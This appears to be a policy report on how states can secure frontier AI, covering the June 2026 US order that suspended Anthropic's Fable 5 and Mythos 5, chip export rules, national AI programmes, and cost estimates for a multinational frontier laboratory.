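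A student model learns from its teacher's answers, so it learns little about subjects on which the teacher refuses to answer. It often does worse on problems unlike its training examples. Distillation also requires a good starting model, and the staff and chips to train it. DeepSeek concluded that going beyond the existing frontier would still take stronger starting models and larger-scale training. The teacher's answers do not reveal how its developers trained it, so distillation is a poor substitute for a researcher who knows why a method worked.

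American companies and officials have repeatedly accused Chinese laboratories of distilling American models without permission. In February 2026 Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed 3.4 million of these exchanges to Moonshot. In July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on outputs from Anthropic's newest public model, Claude Fable 5. He also alleged that Moonshot had access to advanced Nvidia chips covered by American export controls.

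Even if both accusations are true, nobody outside Moonshot can say how much of K3's ability came from Claude. If an average answer had 2,000 tokens, 3.4 million answers would contain about 7 billion tokens, or less than 0.05 per cent of the 15.5 trillion Moonshot used to train Kimi K2. But DeepSeek's experiment shows that a small number of well-chosen examples can make a large difference late in training.

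Fable had been publicly available for less than three weeks when Moonshot released K3, so its answers could hardly have shaped the long pre-training stage. Moonshot would have to retrain K3 without those answers to measure their effect. The alleged chips are a rival explanation, since more computing power would also have improved the model.

The Decoder suggests that K3 is weaker at hacking than at general tasks because it was distilled from Anthropic's models, whose safeguards block most answers about hacking. This is a plausible guess, but Moonshot may instead have put less effort into training K3 to hack.

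### The models that Anthropic withdrew

Of the three substitutes, bought access gives a state the most capability for the least local skill, but it is the easiest to cut off, as Anthropic's customers found in June 2026.

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5, the version for the general public, had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners to use in defending computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and their report reached the US government.

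At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. He ordered it not to give foreign nationals access to either model without a licence and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order applied worldwide, including inside the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. American export rules define a foreign person broadly as anyone who is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident, along with organisations incorporated elsewhere. The order therefore covered both a British official in London and an Indian engineer on a work visa in San Francisco.

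Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company objected that it had seen evidence only of a narrow bypass, which exposed a few minor flaws that other public models could also find.

Later that month Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, had found the same flaws. Anthropic had a strong interest in playing down the danger. But if the report was right, a state that had downloaded Kimi K2.7 could have kept doing that work throughout the withdrawal.

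On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of trusted organisations and their foreign employees. The list covered more than 100 companies and institutions, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). Foreign governments had to wait for access. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that losing access had weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies, and Head Topics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia* names Australia's security agencies among those without access.

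Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but also blocked harmless requests more often. It also promised the government early access to future models and more computing power for testing them. Mythos 5 initially returned only to American organisations, while Anthropic negotiated access for its foreign partners.

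Lawyers doubted that the order was legal. Lutnick relied partly on a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but applied it to every foreigner. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* rejects an argument the department might have made, that distillation makes access equivalent to handing over the technology. It points out that giving a foreigner in America a finished program is not a deemed export, even though people can, with difficulty, reconstruct the source code from it.

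An American company with staff in Canada sued on 23 June. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, later told Congress that no other agency had reviewed the order or needed to, according to S&P Global (2026). For a foreign customer, the order's legal merits mattered less than how quickly it took effect, because Anthropic obeyed it on the day it arrived and a court would have needed much longer to overturn it.

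### The rules in December 2026

By early December, foreigners no longer needed a licence for Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes government testing of new models before release as voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies had also signed a voluntary White House accord. At a meeting on 3 December they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Auditors may make another emergency order less likely, but they cannot guarantee that an ally will keep its access.

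The newest binding control is the November rule on Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres, in force since the 19th. It also covers companies from other countries under an American arms embargo. Suppliers need a licence above a threshold that The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives as 12 million units of "total processing performance". An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, counts for about 15,800 units, so the threshold is

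12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

That is very little compared with the tens of thousands of chips used to train a frontier model. The rule also covers chips already abroad. If a data centre starts serving such customers later, its operator must apply for a licence, and Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) reports that centres already serving them have 90 days to get one. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department had previously advised that supplying computing capacity was outside its rules. A state that owns a data centre on its own soil may therefore still have to follow American rules about who can use it.

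### What national programmes control

Many governments now pay for "sovereign AI", usually meaning models or data centres under national control. All countries other than the United States and China together have only about a tenth of frontier computing power, according to figures that Woodward and Rogoyski took from the Center for a New American Security's Sovereign AI Index. All five programmes below depend on foreigners for something essential, although each controls something useful.

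| | What it controls | What stays foreign |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Money, energy, data centre sites and the Falcon models | American chips; OpenAI and Oracle as operators of Stargate UAE |
| Saudi Arabia | Money, energy, the state company HUMAIN and an Arabic model, ALLaM | American chips and partners such as xAI |
| European Union | Public supercomputers, Mistral's models and ASML's chip-making machines | AI chips and most cloud computing |
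| India | A subsidised pool of more than 38,000 AI chips, and models by the start-up Sarvam | The chips themselves and the most popular AI services |
| Japan | Important chip-making materials and machines, and subsidised model training | Most AI chips, and the IBM technology behind its newest chip factory |

Stargate UAE is the clearest case of a foreign frontier AI company operating in a host state. The Emirati firm G42 agreed in 2025 to build a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI and Oracle to operate, as part of a planned five-gigawatt campus. The Emirates gain construction experience and nearby computing power, and the project gives the United States a reason to take an interest in the country. However, the Emirates do not gain OpenAI's training methods, and the operators' staff can leave the country.

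HUMAIN, which Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund launched in May 2025, follows a similar plan. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed HUMAIN and G42 to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. The November 2026 rule keeps licence requirements for a group of countries that includes Saudi Arabia and the UAE, so each further expansion needs American consent.

The European Union has more to bargain with, because the world's most advanced chips depend on ASML's machines. But withholding those machines would take months or years to hurt American companies, while an American company can disable a model in an afternoon. The European Commission plans up to five "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 AI chips, probably designed by American companies.

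India has plenty of software engineers and has concentrated on Indian languages, which foreign developers used to neglect. In February 2026 Sarvam released models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, which it had trained in India. Training them gave the country staff who can repeat the work, even if the models are well short of the frontier.

Japan's programme relies most directly on imported expertise. Rapidus, a government-backed company, sent engineers to IBM's laboratory in New York State to learn a process for making very advanced chips. Rapidus made its first test transistors in Japan in 2025 and aims for mass production in 2027. Even if it succeeds, Japan would still need competitive AI chip designs and the software to go with them.

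### Managed dependence

A state can accept its reliance on foreign AI and try to limit the damage if a supplier withdraws. It buys the best models for everyday work from several suppliers and keeps a tested open-weight model on its own servers as a reserve. This costs far less than building a frontier model that will be out of date within months. The state can spend the difference on training its forces to use AI, which is often harder than acquiring the models.

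Buying from two companies gives a ministry less protection if one government can order both to stop supplying it. Suppose each company has a 10 per cent chance of cutting the ministry off in a given year. If the causes are unrelated, the chance of losing both that year is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent. If one government can stop both, the chance may be close to 10 per cent. A second American supplier would have been a poor backup in the week Lutnick partly restored access to Mythos 5. On the day he did so, OpenAI announced that, at the US government's request, it would release its own new model first to a few government-approved partners, as Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*.

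The usual objection to managed dependence is that it fails in a crisis, when a state most needs AI. The supplier's government may want to stay out of a war, favour the other side or keep scarce computing power for its own forces. The June withdrawal shows that a state can lose access even when that government is not hostile. Australia lost access because American officials were worried about a flaw in Fable's safeguards, which Australia had done nothing to cause.

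The objection is strong against bought access but weaker against an open-weight model that an army already has working locally in reserve. Switching to that model would set the army back by perhaps four to seven months in cyber tasks, on UK AISI's estimate, which is a real loss but seldom a decisive one. If the seller refused to supply more chips, the army's existing ones would keep running but wear out over years. Building a national model would not solve this, because its makers would train it on the same imported chips.

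Before a crisis, a state needs a reserve model already in place, along with servers to run it, engineers who have practised switching to it, and software that works with more than one model. It also has to replace the reserve model every few months, so it depends on somebody abroad continuing to publish better ones.

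## Could a state hire its way to a frontier AI model?

A state could try to end its dependence on foreign AI developers by recruiting researchers from frontier laboratories to build a frontier model of its own. The argument that this would work has five premises:

1. Enough researchers would come.
2. They would bring the knowledge and skill that the project needs.
3. The state could obtain the compute.
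4. The producer states would not stop the project.
5. The project would last long enough to catch up with a moving frontier.

All five have to be true. Suppose each has an 80 per cent chance of being true if the ones above it are. The chance that the whole project succeeds is then

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

A government could find every premise likely and still have good reason to expect failure.

### Leicht's $500 billion plan

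Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, estimated the cost of such a project in June 2026, days after the directive that led Anthropic to withdraw two models. He thinks no single country could pay for it or withstand American pressure to drop it. The coalition he envisages would start with the European Union, Canada and Australia, and Britain, Japan and South Korea could join later. It would set up a company organised like an American laboratory.

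| What the money pays for over four years | $ billion |
|---|---|
| 3 million advanced Nvidia chips, in data centres | 275–300 |
| Subsidies to keep voters and industry on side | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Buying existing AI companies such as Mistral | 25 |
| Borrowed and rented compute until the data centres open | 25 |
| Electricity and grid improvements | 13 |
| Access to foreign AI agents | 3 |
| Total | 486–511 |

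Leicht admits that he is no expert on chips or data centres, so his largest cost item is worth checking. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at nearly $40 billion. Leicht's chips would need five to six gigawatts of capacity, which would cost $200–240 billion at that price. He budgets more because an inexperienced buyer would have to pay extra for builders and for chips in high demand.

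His staff budget contains a mistake. It has $2.5 billion for about seven founders, $10 billion for 150 senior researchers, $40 billion for 3,000 other technical staff, and $10 billion to compensate recruits for the shares they would lose by leaving their laboratories. (These add up to $62.5 billion, which he rounds up.) But he says the senior researchers would earn $5–8 million a year, and over four years that comes to much less than $10 billion:

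150 × $5 million × 4 = $3 billion

150 × $8 million × 4 = $4.8 billion

Correcting this would save $5.2–7 billion, or just over 1 per cent of the total. The higher figure may be closer to the truth, because Leicht wants to pay close to what Meta reportedly paid its top researchers. Packages of $300 million over four years for 150 people would cost $45 billion, which would raise the total by only about 7 per cent. Chip costs affect the total far more. If the chips and their data centres cost 20 per cent more than Leicht expects, the project needs another $55–60 billion, almost as much as its entire staff budget.

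Leicht says readers can take his essay as a blueprint or as proof, by reduction to absurdity, that nobody will do this. He leans towards the second reading. In an interview that month with podcast host Tom Reed, he said that probably no treasury in the world would happily pay its share.

### A smaller project, and the case against trying

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) had made a more hopeful case seven months earlier. An Oxford research group published the memo, and its 29 signatories include the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. It proposes a shared laboratory for "bridge powers", countries with substantial AI skills and resources that are too small to stay at the frontier alone. It does not name the founding members, though most of the computers the plan would rely on are in the European Union.

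The memo projects the cost of the world's leading training run and leading computing cluster by extending past trends, with growth of 2.4 and 1.9 times a year:

| $ billion | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 6.6 |
| Leading cluster | 3 | 5.7 | 10.8 | 20.6 |

Leicht's estimate for chips and data centres is about fourteen times the price of the 2028 cluster, mostly because it covers more. Abecassis and colleagues price one cluster and say that a leading laboratory may need several such projects a year. Leicht prices everything a laboratory would use over four years, including thousands of experiments and the AI agents that help its researchers. His estimate is the better guide to what a government would pay, because a laboratory that could afford only the final training run could not do the experiments needed to decide what to train.

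The blueprint also assumes that the United States keeps selling chips to the project, and that clever methods can make up for a smaller budget. Its examples are DeepSeek and Mistral, but neither has reached the frontier, and Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that both companies' models performed below the best.

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that frontier training is out of reach for any state that starts with little or no AI capability. The cost of hardware and energy for a leading training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, so a state would have to keep increasing its spending to keep up. Power and cooling equipment takes years to install. The state would also lack the AI laboratories' accumulated know-how, which they say money alone cannot buy. They favor spending tens to hundreds of millions of dollars on running, adapting and testing models built by others instead.

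Their argument is convincing for a small or poor state, but it doesn't settle whether a rich coalition could build a frontier model. They don't estimate the cost for such a coalition, but they do discuss Britain, which has strong researchers and plans to expand its public computing power twentyfold by 2030. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much.

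### Recruiting the researchers

Meta recruited a group of leading researchers within weeks by offering high pay and plenty of chips. A coalition of states could offer both, and Abecassis and colleagues think it could also appeal to people's ties to home. They report that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That figure is a weak guide to how many could be recruited to build a frontier model, because it includes people who left home decades ago and settled in California, as well as professors who may never have trained a large model.

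The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, according to Stanford AI Index figures cited by Woodward and Rogoyski. Other countries may therefore find it easier to keep their own graduates. But this does little for a project that needs veterans of American laboratories, because graduates who never went to America have not learned how those laboratories work.

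Woodward and Rogoyski also say that a state without a research workforce cannot hire one "at national scale". They give no figures, and Leicht's project needs only about 3,200 people. A rich coalition could probably find that many, although Chinese travel controls would keep out many of the researchers still in China. Research leaders will be harder to find. Leicht doubts that the best researchers would join a laboratory built around Mistral or the Canadian company Cohere, which many of them think have already failed. He would first approach a few respected researchers from the member countries and let them recruit the rest. They would want to see chips before giving up their shares in an American company, but a treasury would want a team in place before it bought any.

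Meta's newer models suggest that recruits can bring much of what a new laboratory needs. But a coalition's recruits would lose access to their old employers' AI agents, and Leicht expects agents to make up most of a frontier laboratory's workforce in 2027. He budgets $3 billion for foreign agents over the first 18 months, by which time he hopes the project could build its own.

This is a serious handicap, though perhaps less serious than Leicht suggests. The project could run an open-weight model such as Kimi K3 as its coding agent without anyone's permission, so its researchers would have tools only some months behind the best. Getting 3,000 people from rival companies to work as a team would be harder, since they would be used to different laboratories' software and habits.

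### Getting the chips

DeepSeek is a good test of whether expertise is enough without hardware, because its staff had already built models close to the frontier. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reports leaked remarks that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, made to investors in July 2026. He said he needed 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips to train a frontier model but could get only 16,000 (8 per cent). The full 200,000 would have been more than a quarter of the 750,000 chips that Huawei expected to make that year for all its customers. Liang expected the shortage to last at least three years.

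Executives have an obvious reason to blame their suppliers when talking to investors, and Transformer favours strict export controls. But Moonshot's Kimi K3 fits Liang's explanation. It came closer to the frontier than earlier Chinese models, and Moonshot allegedly trained it on Nvidia chips smuggled into China or rented in Thailand. If so, the company with better chips made the better model. DeepSeek has made capable models despite the shortage, so a lack of chips seems to determine how far behind a skilled team falls rather than whether it can build a capable model at all.

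Some people in host states think staff are scarcer than compute. In Khaleej Times' *How UAE is building AI power through infrastructure, talent* (2026), Spring Fu, who runs a training academy at the Emirati AI university MBZUAI, says a state can buy or build compute quickly but that it sits idle without people who can use it. This is plausible for the Emirates, which have money, energy and American permission to buy chips, though Fu sells training and so has an interest in the claim. For DeepSeek, compute is scarcer than staff, because the scarcest input differs from country to country.

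A Western coalition would be shorter on chips than on power or building sites. Leicht points out that Germany built terminals for imported gas within ten months of the 2022 energy crisis, and he would put data centres in places with available electricity, such as Scandinavia, France and Australia. The European Union's five planned gigafactories would hold about 500,000 chips in total, a sixth of what he thinks the project needs. Abecassis and colleagues expected the gigafactories by 2027, but by March 2026 Leicht thought none would run before 2028.

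### American consent

Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips, would probably like to sell to such a project, because it does not want to depend on a few giant customers. Leicht hopes it would lobby the US government to allow the sales. He would also have the coalition threaten to withhold things American chip companies need, above all ASML's machines, if the United States cut off the chips. He calls this threat the coercion shield. He also thinks American officials might tolerate a rival they did not expect to succeed.

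That last hope would fade as the project improved. A government that cut off its allies over a flaw in Claude Fable 5's safeguards is unlikely to help them build an equally capable model that it cannot control. It could put pressure on them without mentioning AI. Leicht told Reed that it could impose tariffs on unrelated goods or stop sharing intelligence about Ukraine. It could also offer one member chips and data centres in return for leaving the coalition.

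Withholding ASML's machines would do harm only slowly, so the project would suffer first, as soon as a chip delivery was missed. Chips already installed would keep running, so the coalition would be safest buying most of them early, before anyone in Washington took it seriously. It could not buy from China instead while Huawei cannot supply even DeepSeek. American consent is therefore the weakest of the five premises for any state that the United States can pressure, and the coalition would have to keep that consent for years.

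### Chasing a moving frontier

Governments sometimes pay for long and expensive projects to reduce their dependence on an ally. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal of its GPS navigation satellites until 2000, and could still deny the service in a crisis afterward. European states funded their own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. Abecassis and colleagues also cite the aircraft maker Airbus, the physics laboratory CERN and the fusion project ITER, though ITER is many years late.

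Galileo began offering services in 2016, more than a decade after Europe had approved it, and was still worth having because GPS had not changed much in the meantime. An AI project could not be that late and still be worth having. Leicht thinks that if all goes well, his coalition could deploy a frontier model about two years after launch. At 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, the frontier would move 28 points in that time, more than three times the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. He also expects every six months of delay to add about $100 billion to the cost, which would put the total at roughly $600 billion by December 2026.

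The coalition would have to keep spending after it reached the frontier. Leicht thinks a model would stay at the frontier for only about three months. American laboratories pay for the next model partly from sales, but the coalition would have few customers at first. He suggests that governments buy the model and perhaps push domestic companies to use it, though using it would hurt those companies if it were worse than the American models.

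Leicht proposes to keep wavering members in the coalition by making them pay most of their share at the start and forbidding them to sell it early. This could hold the coalition together through one or two changes of government, but it also makes joining a harder decision. He also proposes $80 billion in subsidies to cut energy bills and pay regions that host data centres, in an attempt to keep voters patient when they may dislike AI more each year.

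### Moving a whole laboratory

A state might avoid some of these problems by persuading an existing laboratory to move. The staff would already know how to work together, and would bring their code, records and AI agents. Some Europeans suggested such a move in early 2026, after the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he would declare Anthropic a risk to the military supply chain and bar it from defence contracts.

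Leicht, in *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*, explained that March why Anthropic could not accept. It was about to get around a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips at a 2.2-gigawatt site in the United States, and it had other large deals. All the European Union's public supercomputers had about 57,000 AI chips, so that one site would have roughly 17 times as many, though the chips differ in computing power. If Anthropic became a European company, the US government could also use export controls to cut it off from the chips it had left behind. Anthropic would also lose the chance to be the first large AI company to sell shares on the American stock market, which it needed to pay for more compute.

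A public invitation might even have harmed Anthropic. The company would have had to refuse publicly and firmly to avoid further punishment, and the offer would have helped officials portray it as disloyal.

Leicht would prefer allied governments to attract part of a laboratory by offering it long-term contracts, quicker permits for data centres, lower taxes and looser copyright rules. A country with some of the laboratory's computers in its territory could threaten to switch them off if the company broke a promise of access. But the country would learn little about training models if the company kept its most important research in America. Leicht recognises this as the main way his idea could fail. Such a country would have more bargaining power as a customer but would still be at the first level of the four-level scale.

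### Is it worth following close behind?

A cheaper goal would be to become a fast follower like Mistral. Woodward and Rogoyski report that better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Last year's best model would therefore need only about 35 per cent of its original compute:

0.5^(12/8) ≈ 0.35

This year's leading training run, meanwhile, costs 2.4 to 3.5 times as much as last year's. Dividing 0.35 by these figures gives 0.15 and 0.10, so a model one year behind costs about 10 to 15 per cent as much to train as a frontier model. That is a very large saving, although the estimate covers only the final training run and assumes that the follower can learn the better methods.

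Leicht thinks the money would still be wasted. If the United States lets its allies use the best models, he argues, the allies would do better to buy them than to build worse ones. If it keeps the best models secret, a follower can neither distil them nor see what it should be aiming for, and the leading laboratories' own agents will extend their lead.

Abecassis and colleagues also reject fast following. They argue that the leaders will use their profits to move further ahead, and that using worse models harms a whole economy. National security agencies may also stop the release of open models once these become dangerous enough. But they think a multinational laboratory would be worth having even if it never reached the frontier, because it would leave behind trained people, data and computers, whereas Leicht would rather not start one that cannot reach the frontier.

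Leicht's argument does not cover the cases between full access and none. In June 2026 American allies lost access to two models for weeks, then regained access to one. A government that expects more interruptions, but cannot predict how long they will last, has some use for a year-old model that is entirely its own. Woodward and Rogoyski call such a capability "a floor, not parity", and note that much of a cyber defender's work, such as sorting alerts and reviewing code, does not need the best model.

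A downloaded open-weight model would do most of this for far less money. A follower is worth the extra cost only if foreign developers stop publishing good models, or if the state wants people who know how to train such models. Leicht does not object to governments encouraging private followers through ordinary economic policy.

### What governments had agreed to by December 2026

By early December 2026, no government was publicly known to have committed to a project on Leicht's scale. The closest was the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a new laboratory for research into sovereign AI that Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) announced on 2 December. France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg are behind it, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle*. These countries value its first phase at more than €1 billion. Private partners such as the American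 chip company AMD are to provide €800 million of this over five years, partly as computing time and engineering help.

The seven states are also considering giving the laboratory 100 million hours of chip time a year. That equals about 11,400 chips running day and night:

100,000,000 / 8,760 ≈ 11,400

Leicht's project would have more than 250 times as many. According to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*, the laboratory will work on frontier models and is expected to open in the second quarter of 2027. Libnanews instead reports that it will research simulation, scientific tools and models that predict how physical scenes change. If that is right, the laboratory is a bet on a different route. Leicht considers such bets fine as part of a broader portfolio but a long shot by themselves.

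Other European projects described as "frontier" are smaller. In June the European Commission selected a group led by the Italian company Domyn to build an open-source model in all 24 official EU languages (*Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan for multilingual AI dominance through open-source innovation* gives the model's planned size as more than 400 billion parameters (weights), while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. The German innovation agency SPRIND is running a €125 million competition to create three frontier laboratories and began funding ten teams in July.

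Britain announced the first two contracts under a £180 million scheme on the same day that the European laboratory was announced. The Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* names the winners as Arondite, which will help the armed forces run AI across their systems, and Doubleword, which aims to make computing power cheaper for the government. Neither contract is for training a frontier model. The wider coalition that Leicht hopes for had produced only statements. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) describes how 20 countries and the EU signed a joint call for measures to control frontier models, but Britain did not.

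At an EU summit in November, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said that Europe needed half a trillion euros of investment in AI, a sum as large as Leicht's. cash.ch's *Von der Leyen* reports that she expected the money to come from private investors and the EU's next long-term budget. She was talking about AI investment in general, and the member states had not agreed to spend the money.
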